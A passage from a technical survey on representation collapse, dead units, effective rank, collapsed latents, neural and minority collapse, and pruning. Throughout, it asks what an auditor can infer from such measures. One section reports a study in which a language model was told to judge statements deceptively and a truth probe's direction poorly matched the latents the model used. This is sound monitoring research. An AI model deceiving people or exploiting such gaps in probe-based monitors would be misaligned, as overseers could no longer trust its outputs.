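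The low learning rate also slowed learning. Accuracy during learning averaged only 75.0% over all 500 tasks, and a new network with the same rate learns slowly too. Keeping plasticity in this sense means learning as well as a new network would, so a network may keep its plasticity and still learn poorly.

Another experiment by Nakatsuka and Kubo tested whether networks lose plasticity because their units end up on flat parts of the activation function, where little or no gradient gets through. They took a network that had lost plasticity on Continual ImageNet and gave its units their slopes from early in training, without changing the network's outputs at that moment. Accuracy on the next task rose by 15.7 points. Giving the early network the later slopes lowered its accuracy by 21.2 points. This is strong causal evidence that lost slopes slow learning on these tasks, though restoring the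 early slopes did not help on Permuted MNIST. A dead-unit count is only a crude measure of lost slopes, because a ReLU that is off for 99% of inputs has almost no slope left but still counts as alive.

*Load Balancing Neurons* (Robine, Höftmann and Harmeling, 2026) uses a finer measure, the firing rate, which is the share of inputs that activate a unit. A unit with a firing rate near zero passes on almost no gradient. A unit with a rate near 100% passes on a gradient, but it only adds up its inputs and no longer helps the network compute nonlinear functions. In the paper's networks, firing rates on a long sequence of two-class ImageNet tasks fell towards zero as accuracy fell, which supports the link between inactive units and lost plasticity.

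One remedy that Robine and colleagues tested was Sokar and colleagues' method of resetting dormant units. It almost eliminated units with firing rates near zero, but many units then fired on 75% to 95% of inputs, and accuracy was lower than with the other remedies. Counting only dead units would have made the method look successful. Robine and colleagues' own method adjusts each unit's threshold to keep its firing rate within a target range. On both image benchmarks, it matched or beat the methods that reset units.

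Firing rates are a better guide to plasticity than dead-unit counts, but they are a poor guide to what a unit encodes. Robine and colleagues score a unit by the entropy of its on-off state, which peaks at one bit when the unit is on for half of all inputs. The hazard marker in network B is rarely active, so it would score close to zero even while it worked perfectly.

### Dormant units in language models

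Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, looked for the same link in models trained on ordinary text. They trained transformers with 5 million to 314 million non-embedding parameters on eight languages in turn, using five billion tokens of each, and then repeated the cycle with new text. After each cycle they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, which was not one of the eight, and measured how quickly its prediction loss fell. Every model eventually became worse at learning Vietnamese, and smaller models did so sooner.

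Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues counted a unit as dormant if its average output was at most 1% of its layer's mean. In the 53-million-parameter model, more than 95% of the units in one layer became dormant, and in the 106-million-parameter model, nearly 80% of the units in one layer did. The 12-million-parameter model lost more plasticity than either, yet its share of dormant units stopped rising after the fifth cycle while its learning kept getting worse. They conclude that dormant units alone cannot fully explain the loss of plasticity. The size of the weights and the behaviour of the attention layers did not consistently track it either.

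A unit counted as dormant in these models may also not be fully inactive. The models use a smooth activation function, so a unit with a tiny average output can still receive some gradient. The researchers also measured dormancy on Vietnamese text only, so a unit that responded strongly only to Chinese characters could have counted as dormant even though the model still used it for Chinese.

### Ranks and the demands of a task

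Ranks are better supported than dead-unit counts, because Garrido and colleagues found that accuracy generally rose with effective rank across ordinary training runs. If rank also reflected how much a task requires a network to represent, networks with more demanding tasks should keep a higher rank.

Gowda and Mittal (2026), in *Representations Have Trajectories*, tested this with 2,268 small networks. Each network was trained on 32 examples to multiply a list of 64 numbers by a fixed matrix. The rank of that matrix, which sets how many independent directions the correct answers can occupy, was 1, 4, 16, 24, 32 or 64. The researchers varied the depth, activation function, optimiser and starting weights, and recorded the lowest rank found in any layer.

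The lowest stable rank was almost unrelated to the task. It averaged between 2.72 and 2.83 for each of the six kinds of matrix, and its rank correlation with the rank of the task was 0.008. For effective rank, the correlation was 0.004.

The result is weaker than it sounds because half of the networks started with weight matrices of rank one. About 42% of all the networks were close to rank one after a single training step and never recovered, and very few of those learned the task. The lowest rank was mostly a result of how the researchers had built the networks. The last step of each network is linear, so a network that succeeds in reproducing answers spanning 16 directions needs at least 16 directions in its last hidden layer, although some of them can have very little variance. The experiment does show that a low rank does not mean that the task is easy.

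Gowda and Mittal also trained 192 convolutional networks without skip connections on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. Low rank and failure coincided only at the extreme:

- In 41 networks, the representations in some layer collapsed onto essentially a single direction, and all 41 did no better than guessing.
- In 18 networks, the rank stayed high throughout training, and all 18 failed as well. Their gradients had vanished, so they had hardly learned anything, and the high rank was not a product of training.
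- One network reached 90.35% accuracy with a stable rank of 1.05 in its lowest-ranked layer, very close to the minimum of 1. The lowest effective rank in the same network was 10.4.

The offset may explain the last case. Gowda and Mittal computed stable rank without subtracting the average activation. With an offset of 5, the average accounts for 25/26 of the activations' total squared length, which alone limits this version of the stable rank to at most 1.04. A layer with such a rank could still have activations that vary in many directions around their average. Even a correctly computed rank gives the strongest directions the most weight, and Li and colleagues found that removing those directions from language models barely affected accuracy on a science test.

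### When the rank drops, does performance drop?

Sun, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *SADL*, compare more closely matched pairs of networks. They trained world models on four simulated control tasks. These models learn to predict how a scene will change and use the predictions to choose actions. Ten networks used a fast implementation of attention, and each had a counterpart with the same random seed that used a standard implementation. The two implementations compute the same function apart from rounding, but tiny differences can grow during training.

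After one pass through the data, five of the ten fast networks had a clearly lower effective rank than their counterparts, but the average success rate was nearly the same, at 31.92% for the fast networks and 32.02% for the standard ones. After a second pass, the fast networks averaged 39.96% and the standard ones 48.85%. Sun and colleagues give success rates for these networks only as averages over all ten, so we can't tell whether the five with the lower rank did worse. The average rank was also almost identical in the two groups, so gains in some networks must have offset losses in others, and the same may be true of success. These averages therefore can't show whether the drop in rank was harmless after the first pass or harmful after the second.

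A related world model called INTACT has results for individual networks. In one run, effective rank fell from 13.7 to 6.6 between the first and fifth passes while the success rate fell from 55.67% to 24.75%, as the damage view predicts. Three other networks are less tidy. For each of them, Sun and colleagues measured how much of the representation's total squared length came from differences between inputs, and the rest came from the average that all inputs share. This share equals 1/(1 + γ²), so it is the offset in another form:

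| Share from differences between inputs | Offset | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.19% | 22.7 | 27.0% |
| 5.3% | 4.2 | 92.3% |
| 7.1% | 3.6 | 79.0% |

The network with almost no variation failed, but of the other two, the one with less variation did better. With only three networks, the order of those two could easily be due to chance.

Sun and colleagues also raised both rank and performance by adding a penalty that applies when the encoder's output varies too little to support what the next layer needs. None of the ten networks with this penalty had a drop in rank, and their average success rate was 65% after one pass. A different penalty, which also encourages varied representations, was less reliable. Of 24 INTACT networks trained with it at various strengths, five had representations whose squared length came mostly from differences between inputs, but still succeeded less than 30%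 of the time at one of the two evaluations. Variation unrelated to the task raises rank just as well as variation the task needs.

Effective rank can even be highest when a representation has collapsed almost completely. In ten networks trained without any protection against collapse, all inputs ended up with practically the same vector. The remaining differences were mostly rounding errors spread over many directions, so the median effective rank was 69.4, compared with 52.7 for the networks with the successful penalty. Effective rank divides each eigenvalue by the total of all eigenvalues, so it does not show that this total has shrunk to almost nothing.

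### What a count or a rank can establish

An abnormal count of dead units is good evidence that something has gone wrong in a layer, and the offset helps identify the cause. In a ReLU layer with random starting weights, an offset of 15 is enough to explain about 39% of the units being dead before training. If the offset is 1 and a third of the units are dead, the cause must be something else, such as a learning rate that is too high or inputs that vary in only a few directions. Norton therefore recommends reporting the offset alongside any count of dead units. A rank close to one is a similar warning, provided it is measured after subtracting the average and some real variation remains.

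Finding the cause does not identify what was lost. Suppose an engineer subtracts the average from the inputs to network B's layer, retrains it, and finds all four units alive. The engineer now knows that the offset had made the fourth unit inactive. But the count would be four whether the revived unit encoded the hazard, encoded the length of the report, or duplicated another unit. The rank could rule out an exact duplicate, but it could not distinguish the hazard from the length of the report.

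## Whether collapsed dimensions still hold information

A dimension that hardly varies may still encode something. Suppose training shrinks network B's hazard marker instead of fixing it at 0, so that the marker equals 0.001 on a dangerous report and 0 on every other. Its variance falls by a factor of a million, so it would count as collapsed under any ordinary threshold. But multiplying it by 1,000 restores the original marker, which would be impossible if training had fixed it at 0. Shrinking the marker reduces its amplitude (how much it varies across inputs) but preserves its content (what the variation encodes).

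Most researchers who study collapse measure amplitude and assume that information disappears with it. Clapham and colleagues first identified what the usual criteria for collapse have in common, then tested that assumption on autoencoders.

### One measure under three restrictions

The active-units rule uses the variance of a latent's mean μ across inputs. The KL penalty includes the average of μ². Clapham and colleagues' own criterion is the entropy of μ. They show that all three measure how well someone could predict μ without seeing the input. The predictor chooses a probability density for μ and pays the average of −ln(density) over the values that occur. The criteria differ only in which densities the predictor may choose:

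| Densities allowed | Lowest average cost | Matching criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Only the prior, with mean 0 and variance 1 | ½ ln 2π + ½ E[μ²] | The part of the KL penalty that depends on μ |
| Any bell curve | ½ ln(2πe Var(μ)) | The variance in the active-units rule |
| Any density | h(μ), the entropy of μ | The entropy criterion |

This is the idea behind usable information, applied to a single latent. A wider choice can only lower the cost, so the costs never rise from one row to the next. If μ follows a bell curve centred on 0 with a variance of 0.0001, for example, the cost is 0.919 nats with the prior alone and −3.186 nats with the best bell curve. It stays at −3.186 when every density is allowed, because the best density is already a bell curve. (Costs can be negative because a density can exceed 1.)

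A low variance therefore forces a low entropy, but entropy can also be low when variance is high. For example, if μ is always very close to either −1 or +1, its variance is about 1 and its entropy is very low. Such cases were rare in practice, and the entropy criterion disagreed with the 0.01 variance rule on only 52 of about 5,900 latents.

The agreement between the three measures shows which latents have a low amplitude, but not whether they hold information, because all three depend on scale. Multiplying a latent by 0.001 lowers its entropy by 6.9 nats, whatever it encodes.

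### Reading labels from collapsed latents

To look for content, Clapham and colleagues trained linear classifiers to predict an image's label from the means of its latents. They did this for three kinds of autoencoder:

- The ordinary variational autoencoder has the fixed prior described earlier. They varied the weight of its KL penalty.
- The identifiable variational autoencoder has a prior that depends on the label, and its encoder receives the label along with the image.
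- The least-volume autoencoder has no prior and no noise. Its training penalises the volume that the codes occupy.

The images came from MNIST (handwritten digits), smallNORB (photographs of toys in five categories) and dSprites (drawings of three simple shapes). Before training the classifiers, the researchers rescaled every latent to the same spread, which removed all differences in amplitude. One classifier used only the live latents, and another used both the live and collapsed latents. A third used the live latents plus as many random noise inputs as there were collapsed latents, to check whether extra inputs raise accuracy by themselves.

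| Autoencoder and images | Live latents only | Live and collapsed latents | Live latents and noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiable, MNIST | 97.4% | 98.5% | 96.7% |
| Identifiable, smallNORB | 63.8% | 96.7% | 61.2% |
| Identifiable, dSprites | 43.1% | 80.1% | 42.0% |
| Ordinary, smallNORB | 54.1% | 60.5% | 53.4% |
| Ordinary, dSprites | 44.1% | 50.4% | 44.3% |
| Least-volume, MNIST | 78.4% | 86.7% | 74.4% |
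| Least-volume, smallNORB | 68.4% | 79.0% | 65.0% |
| Least-volume, dSprites | 43.1% | 47.5% | 42.7% |

Adding the collapsed latents raised accuracy in every case, while adding noise almost always lowered it. The gains were very large for the identifiable autoencoder on smallNORB and dSprites, and modest for the other two kinds of autoencoder.

Clapham and colleagues tested whether the collapsed latents were just weak copies of the live ones. They used regression to subtract everything the live latents could predict about the collapsed ones, then repeated the test on the identifiable autoencoder. Accuracy barely changed, going from 96.35% to 96.22% on smallNORB and from 80.13% to 80.28% on dSprites.

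A more serious objection is that the identifiable autoencoder's encoder receives the label as an input, so finding the label in its latents is not much of a discovery. Clapham and colleagues suggest that the prior itself puts it there. A latent escapes the KL penalty by matching its prior, and here the prior depends on the label, so even a latent that the decoder ignores may carry a faint copy. They therefore looked for properties that are statistically independent of the label, which a copy of the label could not reveal:

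| Property | Guessing | Live latents only | Live and collapsed latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the shape, dSprites | 16.7% | 41.0% | 51.2% |
| Position of the shape, dSprites | 3.1% | 17.1% | 23.0% |
| Horizontal camera angle, smallNORB | 5.6% | 14.7% | 18.5% |
| Vertical camera angle, smallNORB | 11.1% | 16.1% | 19.4% |

These gains are much smaller than the gains for the label, but random noise produced none of them.

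The other control removed the label from training. Clapham and colleagues gave an ordinary variational autoencoder 128 latents for dSprites, far more than it needed, and 118 of them collapsed. Adding those 118 to the live latents raised accuracy by about 7 points for size, 8 for orientation and 18 to 22 for position. Even without rescaling, the collapsed latents alone predicted the shape with 53.7% accuracy, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Collapsed latents can therefore retain content without a special prior, and having many spare latents seems to be enough. This control used only one trained model, so the exact figures could easily change with another.

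In that model, hardly any collapsed latent was informative by itself. Only 34% of them identified the shape better than chance, compared with 94% in the identifiable autoencoder. One would expect half to do so even if none of them encoded the shape. The 53.7% must have come from combining many very weak signals. Someone who inspected the 118 latents one at a time would probably have concluded that they held no information.

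Clapham and colleagues summarise their results as "Collapse suppresses amplitude, not content." This seems right for the identifiable autoencoder. After equalising amplitudes, they divided the credit for the classifier's accuracy between live and collapsed latents, and this autoencoder's collapsed latents received about as much as randomly chosen groups of the same size. The summary is somewhat too strong for the ordinary and least-volume autoencoders. Their collapsed latents received 3.7 and 3.6 points less than random groups, so they held less information about the label than their number would suggest.

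All of this evidence comes from small convolutional autoencoders trained on simple images, so it does not establish that collapsed dimensions in a large language model hold information.

### What the noise destroys

The classifiers in these experiments take each latent's mean as input, but the decoder receives only a random draw around that mean. For a collapsed latent, the draw has a standard deviation of about 1, while the average means for different labels are only about 0.01 apart.

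When Clapham and colleagues gave the classifiers random draws instead of means, the content of the collapsed latents disappeared:

| Collapsed latents only | Read from the means | Read from random draws | Most common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiable, MNIST | 85.0% | 10.4% | 11.6% |
| Identifiable, smallNORB | 87.5% | 20.1% | 21.2% |
| Identifiable, dSprites | 74.9% | 33.3% | 34.4% |
| Ordinary, smallNORB | 37.3% | 19.7% | 21.2% |

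The live latents hardly suffered, because their noise is much weaker. On MNIST their accuracy fell only from 96.9% to 95.6%.

If the noise has a constant standard deviation σ, the information that a draw z contains about the input X has an upper limit:

I(X; z) ≤ ½ ln(1 + Var(μ)/σ²)

The means of the most fully collapsed latents had a standard deviation of about 0.0062. With σ = 1, each of these latents can carry at most about 0.00002 nats of information. Identifying one of five equally common categories takes 1.6 nats.

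This explains how Burda and colleagues could delete collapsed latents with almost no effect on their models' scores, even though such latents can still hold information. The deletion test measured what the decoder could use, and the decoder received only noisy samples. Someone with access to the encoder can read the means directly and recover information the decoder couldn't use.

### Classes that merge without disappearing

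The same question applies to neural collapse in image classifiers. Its usual measure, NC1, compares the spread within classes with the distance between them, so a class can look like a single point while its members remain distinct. Suppose two classes have averages at −1 and +1 on one axis, and each class splits into two equal groups, 0.01 to either side of its average. If each group has a standard deviation of 0.001, NC1 is about 0.00005, which looks like complete collapse. But the two groups in each class are 20 standard deviations apart, so a threshold can separate them almost perfectly.

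Yang and colleagues found this kind of structure in a real network. They merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five pairs, such as airplanes with dogs and cats with ships, and trained a ResNet-18 image classifier on the five merged labels until neural collapse occurred. To try to recover the original classes without using the original labels, they compressed the last layer's representations to two dimensions with t-SNE, a method for plotting high-dimensional data, and divided each merged class into two clusters. They then trained a linear classifier on the uncompressed representations, using the ten clusters as labels.

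The classifier sorted new images into the ten original classes with over 93% accuracy, about the same as the same network trained on all ten labels from the start. The separate clusters were still visible after 1,000 passes through the data. Yang and colleagues also proved that, in a simplified network with one hidden layer, training can leave two groups with the same label much farther apart than the members of each group are from one another.

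The researchers knew that each merged class contained exactly two original classes, and they matched clusters to classes in whichever way gave the highest accuracy. An auditor looking for an unknown subgroup would have neither advantage.

The structure also does not always survive. VGG, a different network design, showed no separation within the merged classes, even early in training, and Yang and colleagues could not explain why. Similar classes were harder to separate. When they trained ResNet-18 on the 20 broad labels of CIFAR-100, which group related things, bicycles overlapped with motorcycles and crabs with lobsters. The overlap appeared in two-dimensional plots, so a probe trained on labelled examples might still have told these classes apart.

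Training can also undo a distinction the network has already learned, as Xue and colleagues found with subclass features in supervised contrastive learning. *A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Lee, Oh and colleagues, 2025) traces this kind of merging to a poor balance between the supervised and self-supervised parts of the loss, and derives guidelines for setting that balance.

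Collapse can therefore shrink a distinction, and in some networks it may remove it. The outcome seems to depend on the loss, the network's design and how different the merged inputs are. Network B's dangerous reports probably resemble ordinary storage reports more than dogs resemble airplanes, so the distinction between them may be more likely to be lost.

### When faint content is out of reach

Low numerical precision, like noise, can make faint content unreadable. Many language models use bfloat16, a 16-bit number format in which the values just above 1 are about 0.008 apart. If a dimension is normally 1 and a hazard raises it to 1.001, the value rounds back to 1 and the signal is lost. The same signal would survive in a dimension that is normally 0, because the format has much finer steps near zero. A large offset can therefore destroy faint content, in addition to silencing units.

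A probe can also miss information that is intact. If a marker has shrunk by a factor of 1,000, a linear probe needs a weight 1,000 times as large to read it. Researchers commonly penalise the squares of a probe's weights to stop it from fitting chance patterns, so the penalty on this weight would be a million times as large. That penalty may outweigh the benefit of reading the marker, in which case training produces a probe that ignores it.

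Clapham and colleagues measured this effect in the identifiable autoencoder. On smallNORB, their standard probe was 20.7 points less accurate on the original latents than on the rescaled ones. Weakening the probe's weight penalty reduced the gap to 0.4 points on smallNORB and from 21.5 points to 0.1 on dSprites. The original latents already contained the information, but a linear probe needed large weights to read it, so the initial gaps were due more to the probe than to the autoencoder.

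These two obstacles do not necessarily affect a model's later layers in the same way as an outside probe. A later layer may have learned the large weights that a penalty discourages in a probe. It may also have zero weight on a dimension that a probe can decode perfectly.

### Erased, unused and used

A concept can be in one of three states at a given layer. It is erased if the layer's activations no longer differ between inputs with and without it. It is present but unused if some decoder could recover it from the activations but the model's behaviour does not depend on it. It is present and used if changing it in the activations changes what the model does.

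Philosophers and neuroscientists make similar distinctions. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, distinguish representations that carry information, those that carry useful information in a usable format, and those that causally affect the rest of the system. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses criteria proposed by the philosopher Harding, which require both that the information be present and that the system use it to perform its task.

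A probe cannot show that a network uses information, because the probe learns its own weights instead of using the network's. Suppose the hazard marker in network B works perfectly but the next layer gives it a weight of zero. A probe would detect every dangerous report, yet switching the marker on or off would not change the network's output. To test whether the network uses the marker, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes.

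Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, studied small transformers that predict closing brackets in sequences such as "([{}])". Their probes could predict how deeply nested each position was, with a correlation of 0.67 between predicted and true depth in the harder tasks. Removing the directions that encoded depth did not lower accuracy on those tasks. But blocking a closing bracket's attention to the matching opening bracket lowered accuracy on distant pairs by almost 97 percentage points, while blocking a random connection lowered it by about one point.

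When Sharma and colleagues intervened on the quantities from which the model computes its attention, they found signs that attention draws on the depth and distance directions. Removing these directions from the main activations had no effect, which makes depth look present but unused, but the model may have had another way to reach the same answer. An intervention with no effect shows only that the model can do without the content in that place and on that task.

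A failed probe is also poor evidence that a model doesn't use some piece of information. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a vision transformer that counts objects in simple images. They took the activations for one object in a two-object image and copied them to the matching place in a one-object image. In the middle layers, this changed the model's answer from 1 to 2, even though probes recovered the count poorly from such activations. In the final layers, probes recovered the count with over 90% accuracy, but copying the activations no longer changed the answer.

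The most relevant test for auditors concerns truthfulness. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a probe that reads whether a statement is true from the activations of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a language model. They told the model to judge statements deceptively and used a sparse autoencoder to split its activations into latents. They ranked the latents by how closely they matched the probe's direction and by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only about 12% of the top latents were the same in both rankings.

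Removing 16 latents that were on both lists changed the model's answer on 13% of statements, and removing 54 changed it on 27%. Removing 16 that were only on the probe's list changed it on 6%, and removing 16 random ones changed it on 1%. The latents only on the probe's list had a much larger effect on the probe's own reading, as one would expect if they mostly carry content that the model does not use for this answer.

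The difference was smaller when Tiwari and colleagues repeated the test on five samples of the data, at 10.5% for shared latents and 5.9% for those that only the probe favoured. Removing the shared latents did not make the model more honest, but mostly changed "True" to "False", whether or not that was correct. The experiment is good evidence that a probe's direction is a poor guide to what the model uses, but Tiwari and colleagues did not find latents that turn deception on or off.

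How much a model uses the information that can be decoded from it also varies between models. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports that four language models all encode relations, such as that between a category and its members, in a form that can be decoded linearly. Changing the directions that encode these relations affected the predictions of two Llama models fairly strongly, but often had little effect on Qwen3 14B, even where the relations were easy to decode.

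### What each state means for an auditor

If a concept is erased from every activation at a layer, nothing after that layer can respond to its presence in the input. This would reassure an auditor who fears that the model reacts to a hidden phrase, but an auditor who wants to use that layer's activations to flag dangerous reports needs the relevant information to remain. Erasure is also hard to establish, since a probe may fail because the content is faint, encoded nonlinearly or spread thinly over many dimensions, and low variance shows only that the content's amplitude is small.

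If a model represents and uses a concept, the concept's share of the variance is a poor guide to its importance. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that learned to report two properties of its inputs, one easy to compute and one hard. It reported both perfectly on new inputs, but in the layer just before the output, the easy property accounted for over 50% of the variance and the hard one for only about 5%. This was partly because the network learned the easy property first, and the difference shrank when the researchers trained it on the hard one first. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) found that a property's frequency in the data also affects its share of the variance. An auditor who examined only the directions with the most variance could therefore miss a property that the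 model fully relies on.

Content that a model represents but doesn't use can still help an auditor monitor inputs, because a probe can flag a dangerous report even if the model would have ignored the danger. But such content is weak evidence about the model's own aims. A probe can detect deception-related content when the model isn't deceiving anyone, so an auditor who treats every detection as misconduct will raise false alarms.

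Information that a model does not use may still be unsafe. Baker and colleagues point out that a network can be adapted to a new task as long as it contains the right information in a usable format, even if it has not used that information before. If a model holds dangerous knowledge that it does not act on, a little further training might be enough to make that knowledge affect its behaviour. An auditor who shows that the knowledge is unused has therefore cleared only the current model, and would need to check again after any further training.

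## Whether rare concepts are lost first

Rarity alone can make a concept's amplitude look negligible. A marker that is 1 on a share p of inputs and 0 on the others has a variance of p(1 − p), as in the earlier example for the active-units rule. If a concept instead shifts the representation by an amount a along one direction, its variance is

p(1 − p)a²

A concept with a strength of 10 present in one of every 100,000 inputs has a variance of 0.001. A concept with a strength of 0.5 present in a tenth of inputs has a variance of 0.0225. If training discards every direction with a variance below 0.01, as a standard linear variational autoencoder does when its noise variance is 0.01, it keeps the weak concept and loses the strong one. The rare concept would need a strength of about 32 to survive. Losing it causes a squared error of about 100 on each input that contains it, but adds only 0.001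 to the average over all inputs.

Effective rank would barely change if the rare concept were lost. A representation with 100 directions of variance 1 has an effective rank of 100. Adding the common concept as a new direction raises this to 100.108, while adding the rare one raises it to only 100.008. Suppose a researcher estimates the rank from 25,600 inputs, the number used in RankMe. If the data follow a bell curve in each direction, chance differences between the measured variances lower the estimate by about 0.2, roughly 25 times the effect of the rare concept. There is also a 77% chance that the sample contains no example of the rare concept.

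This arithmetic assumes that the concept has its own direction. If the network represents a hazard as an unusual combination of common properties, such as the names of two chemicals, those properties can keep their directions, and a nonlinear reader may still detect the combination. The arithmetic also assumes that training minimises squared error. Under a different loss, Li and colleagues' small linear model learned the rare classes. Finally, it treats the strength a as fixed. If the task requires a rare concept, the network can learn larger weights for it, unless a penalty on large weights outweighs the benefit.

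### Minority collapse

Image classifiers are a good test of whether networks lose rare concepts first, because researchers can choose how many training examples each class has. Fang, He and colleagues (2021) analysed a simplified classifier with several large classes and several small ones in *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*. They treated the last-layer representation of each training example as a list of numbers that could take any values, as though the earlier layers could produce any output. The last layer has one weight vector per class, and multiplying it by the representation gives the score for that class. The model limits the average squared length of both the weight vectors and the representations.

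With equal class sizes, the weight vectors spread out evenly, as in neural collapse. As the imbalance ratio R (the size of a large class divided by the size of a small one) increases, the weight vectors of the small classes move closer together. In Fang and colleagues' numerical solutions, these vectors become identical once R passes a finite threshold. The network then can't tell the small classes apart, because it gives them all the same probability on every input. Fang and colleagues call this minority collapse. The large classes account for most of the loss and the size of the weights is limited, so the loss is lowest when the weights mainly separate the large classes. Fang and colleagues proved that the small classes' vectors converge as R goes to infinity, but not that they become identical at a finite R.

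The same pattern appeared in real networks trained on photographs and pictures of clothing. In one experiment, Fang and colleagues kept each small class at five or six training images and added images only to the large classes. At an R of 1,000, accuracy on new images from the small classes got worse, even though the number of training images for those classes had not changed.

In *Imbalance Trouble*, Thrampoulidis, Kini and colleagues (2022) objected that networks in practice usually classify all their training images correctly, which is impossible after minority collapse. They solved a similar model and found that, in the limit where the penalties on weights and representations vanish, every training example ends up with the same margin (the gap between the correct class's score and the other scores), whatever the size of its class. This makes sense because cross-entropy, the usual classification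 loss, counts every example equally. Once the network fits the common examples well, most of the remaining loss comes from the rare ones.

Imbalance still distorts this solution, but gradually. For ten classes, half of them small, Thrampoulidis and colleagues' formula gives an angle between the weight vectors of two small classes of 70° when R is 100 and 48° when R is 1,000, compared with 96° when all classes are the same size. The angle reaches zero only as R goes to infinity.

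Hong and Ling (2023), in *Neural Collapse for Unconstrained Feature Model under Cross-entropy Loss with Imbalanced Data*, found the threshold that reconciles the two results. Let n be the number of examples in each small class, N the total number of examples, and λ the geometric mean of the penalty strengths on the weights and the representations. The small classes merge when

λ > √n / N

With five classes of 500 images and five of 100, N is 3,000 and the threshold is 10/3,000, or about 0.0033. Hong and Ling trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with these class sizes, and its predictions for the small classes merged at that value. But all ten classes merged at a weaker penalty than the theory predicted.

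The threshold also shows how imbalanced the classes can be before minority collapse occurs. With five large classes and five small ones of 100 images each, a λ of 0.005 causes collapse at a ratio of only 3 to 1, which Hong and Ling confirmed by experiment. By the same formula, the critical ratio rises to 39 when λ is 0.0005 and to 399 when λ is 0.00005. As λ goes to zero, the critical ratio grows without limit, which agrees with Thrampoulidis and colleagues' result that collapse need not occur when the penalties are weak. Fang and colleagues were also right that collapse can occur at a finite imbalance.

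Dang, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Collapse for Cross-entropy Class-Imbalanced Learning with Unconstrained ReLU Features Model*, derived a similar threshold for representations that cannot be negative, such as the outputs of ReLU units. It applies to each class separately. With K classes, a class collapses if its number of examples is at most

N²λ² K / (K − 1)

With ten classes, 3,000 images and a λ of 1/300, any class with 111 or fewer images collapses, meaning that the layer represents every image in that class as the zero vector. The layer's units remain active on other classes.

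### Separated in training, confused in testing

Avoiding minority collapse on the training images does not mean that a network can recognise rare classes in new ones. Thrampoulidis and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks with an imbalance ratio of 100, giving five classes about 5,000 images each and the other five about 50 each. All the networks learned to classify their training images correctly, but their error rates on new images differed enormously:

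| Images | Error on large classes | Error on small classes |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.02% | 6.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 4.8% | 28.6% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 9.7% | 98.1% |

The small classes were equally rare in all three datasets, so rarity cannot explain the differences between the datasets. Fifty examples seem to be enough to learn the shape of a digit, but far too few to learn what distinguishes horses from other animals in photographs. With equal class sizes, the error on the same five CIFAR-10 classes was only 13.8%, so rarity greatly increased the error where the classes were hard to learn.

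A 98% error rate also does not prove that the representation has lost the small classes. In Thrampoulidis and colleagues' theory, the weight vectors of the large classes are about 2.4 times as long as those of the small ones at this ratio, which biases predictions towards the large classes. They cite earlier researchers who improved accuracy on small classes by rescaling the scores after training. Rescaling leaves the representation unchanged, so the representation must already have contained some information about the small classes that the original classifier failed to use. Unlike the error rates in the table, a probe trained on equal numbers of examples from each class could measure how much information remains.

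### What pruned image networks forget

Compression can remove capacity that a network was using for rare classes. Engineers compress networks by pruning them or by quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits. *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (Hooker, Courville and colleagues, 2019) was the first systematic study of which classes and images compression harms.

They trained 30 networks at each level of pruning and recorded the most common prediction for every test image. They counted an image as affected if this prediction differed from the most common one among 30 unpruned networks. For each class, they also tested whether its accuracy had changed by significantly more or less than the overall accuracy. The results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and 50,000 test images, were:

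| Network | Overall accuracy | Classes with a significant change | Affected images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 76.68% | – | – |
| 50% of weights removed | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 90% of weights removed | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |
| 16-bit weights | 76.65% | 58 | 2,019 |
| 8-bit weights, fixed-point | 76.46% | 119 | 2,093 |

Removing half the weights lowered overall accuracy by less than one point but significantly changed the relative accuracy of 170 classes. Some of these changes are noise. At the 5% significance level that Hooker and colleagues used, about 50 of 1,000 classes would show a significant change by chance, and 16-bit storage, which hardly changes a network, produced significant changes in 58. It also produced about 2,000 affected images, so two sets of 30 similar networks probably disagree on roughly that many. The effect of removing 90% of the weights is much too large to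 be noise.

The affected images were difficult, but not necessarily rare. Even unpruned networks classified only 39.8% of them correctly. Hooker and colleagues asked 85 people to examine 1,230 images, about half of them affected. The participants judged the official label wrong or inadequate for 20% of the affected images and 9% of the others. They also judged that 44% of the affected images required a fine distinction between similar classes, compared with 9% of the others. Hooker and colleagues interpret their results as showing that pruned networks forget less frequent instances, but ImageNet's classes are fairly similar in size, so this experiment is better evidence that pruning harms difficult cases than that it harms rare ones.

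A more direct test uses data in which some classes really are rare. In *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability* (September 2026), Khalid, Saleem and colleagues pruned two kinds of image network trained on medical images. One dataset has 78,506 training X-rays labelled with 20 categories. The most common, "no finding", applies to 44,625 X-rays, and the rarest, air in the centre of the chest, applies to 88. The other has eight kinds of skin lesion, with between 203 and 10,944 training images each.

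Khalid and colleagues removed between 5% and 95% of the weights in steps of five points, and compared four ways of choosing which weights to remove:

- Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights.
- SNIP removes the weights whose removal is estimated to change the loss least.
- GraSP tries to preserve the gradients that later training will need.
- Random pruning is a baseline.

Each class's score was its average precision, which measures how well the network ranks images of that class above other images. With all four pruning methods, both datasets and both kinds of network, rarer classes generally lost 20% of their original score after less pruning than common ones, and they generally lost more by the time 95% of the weights were gone. Some classes were exceptions, and SNIP occasionally improved a class's score at low or moderate levels of pruning.

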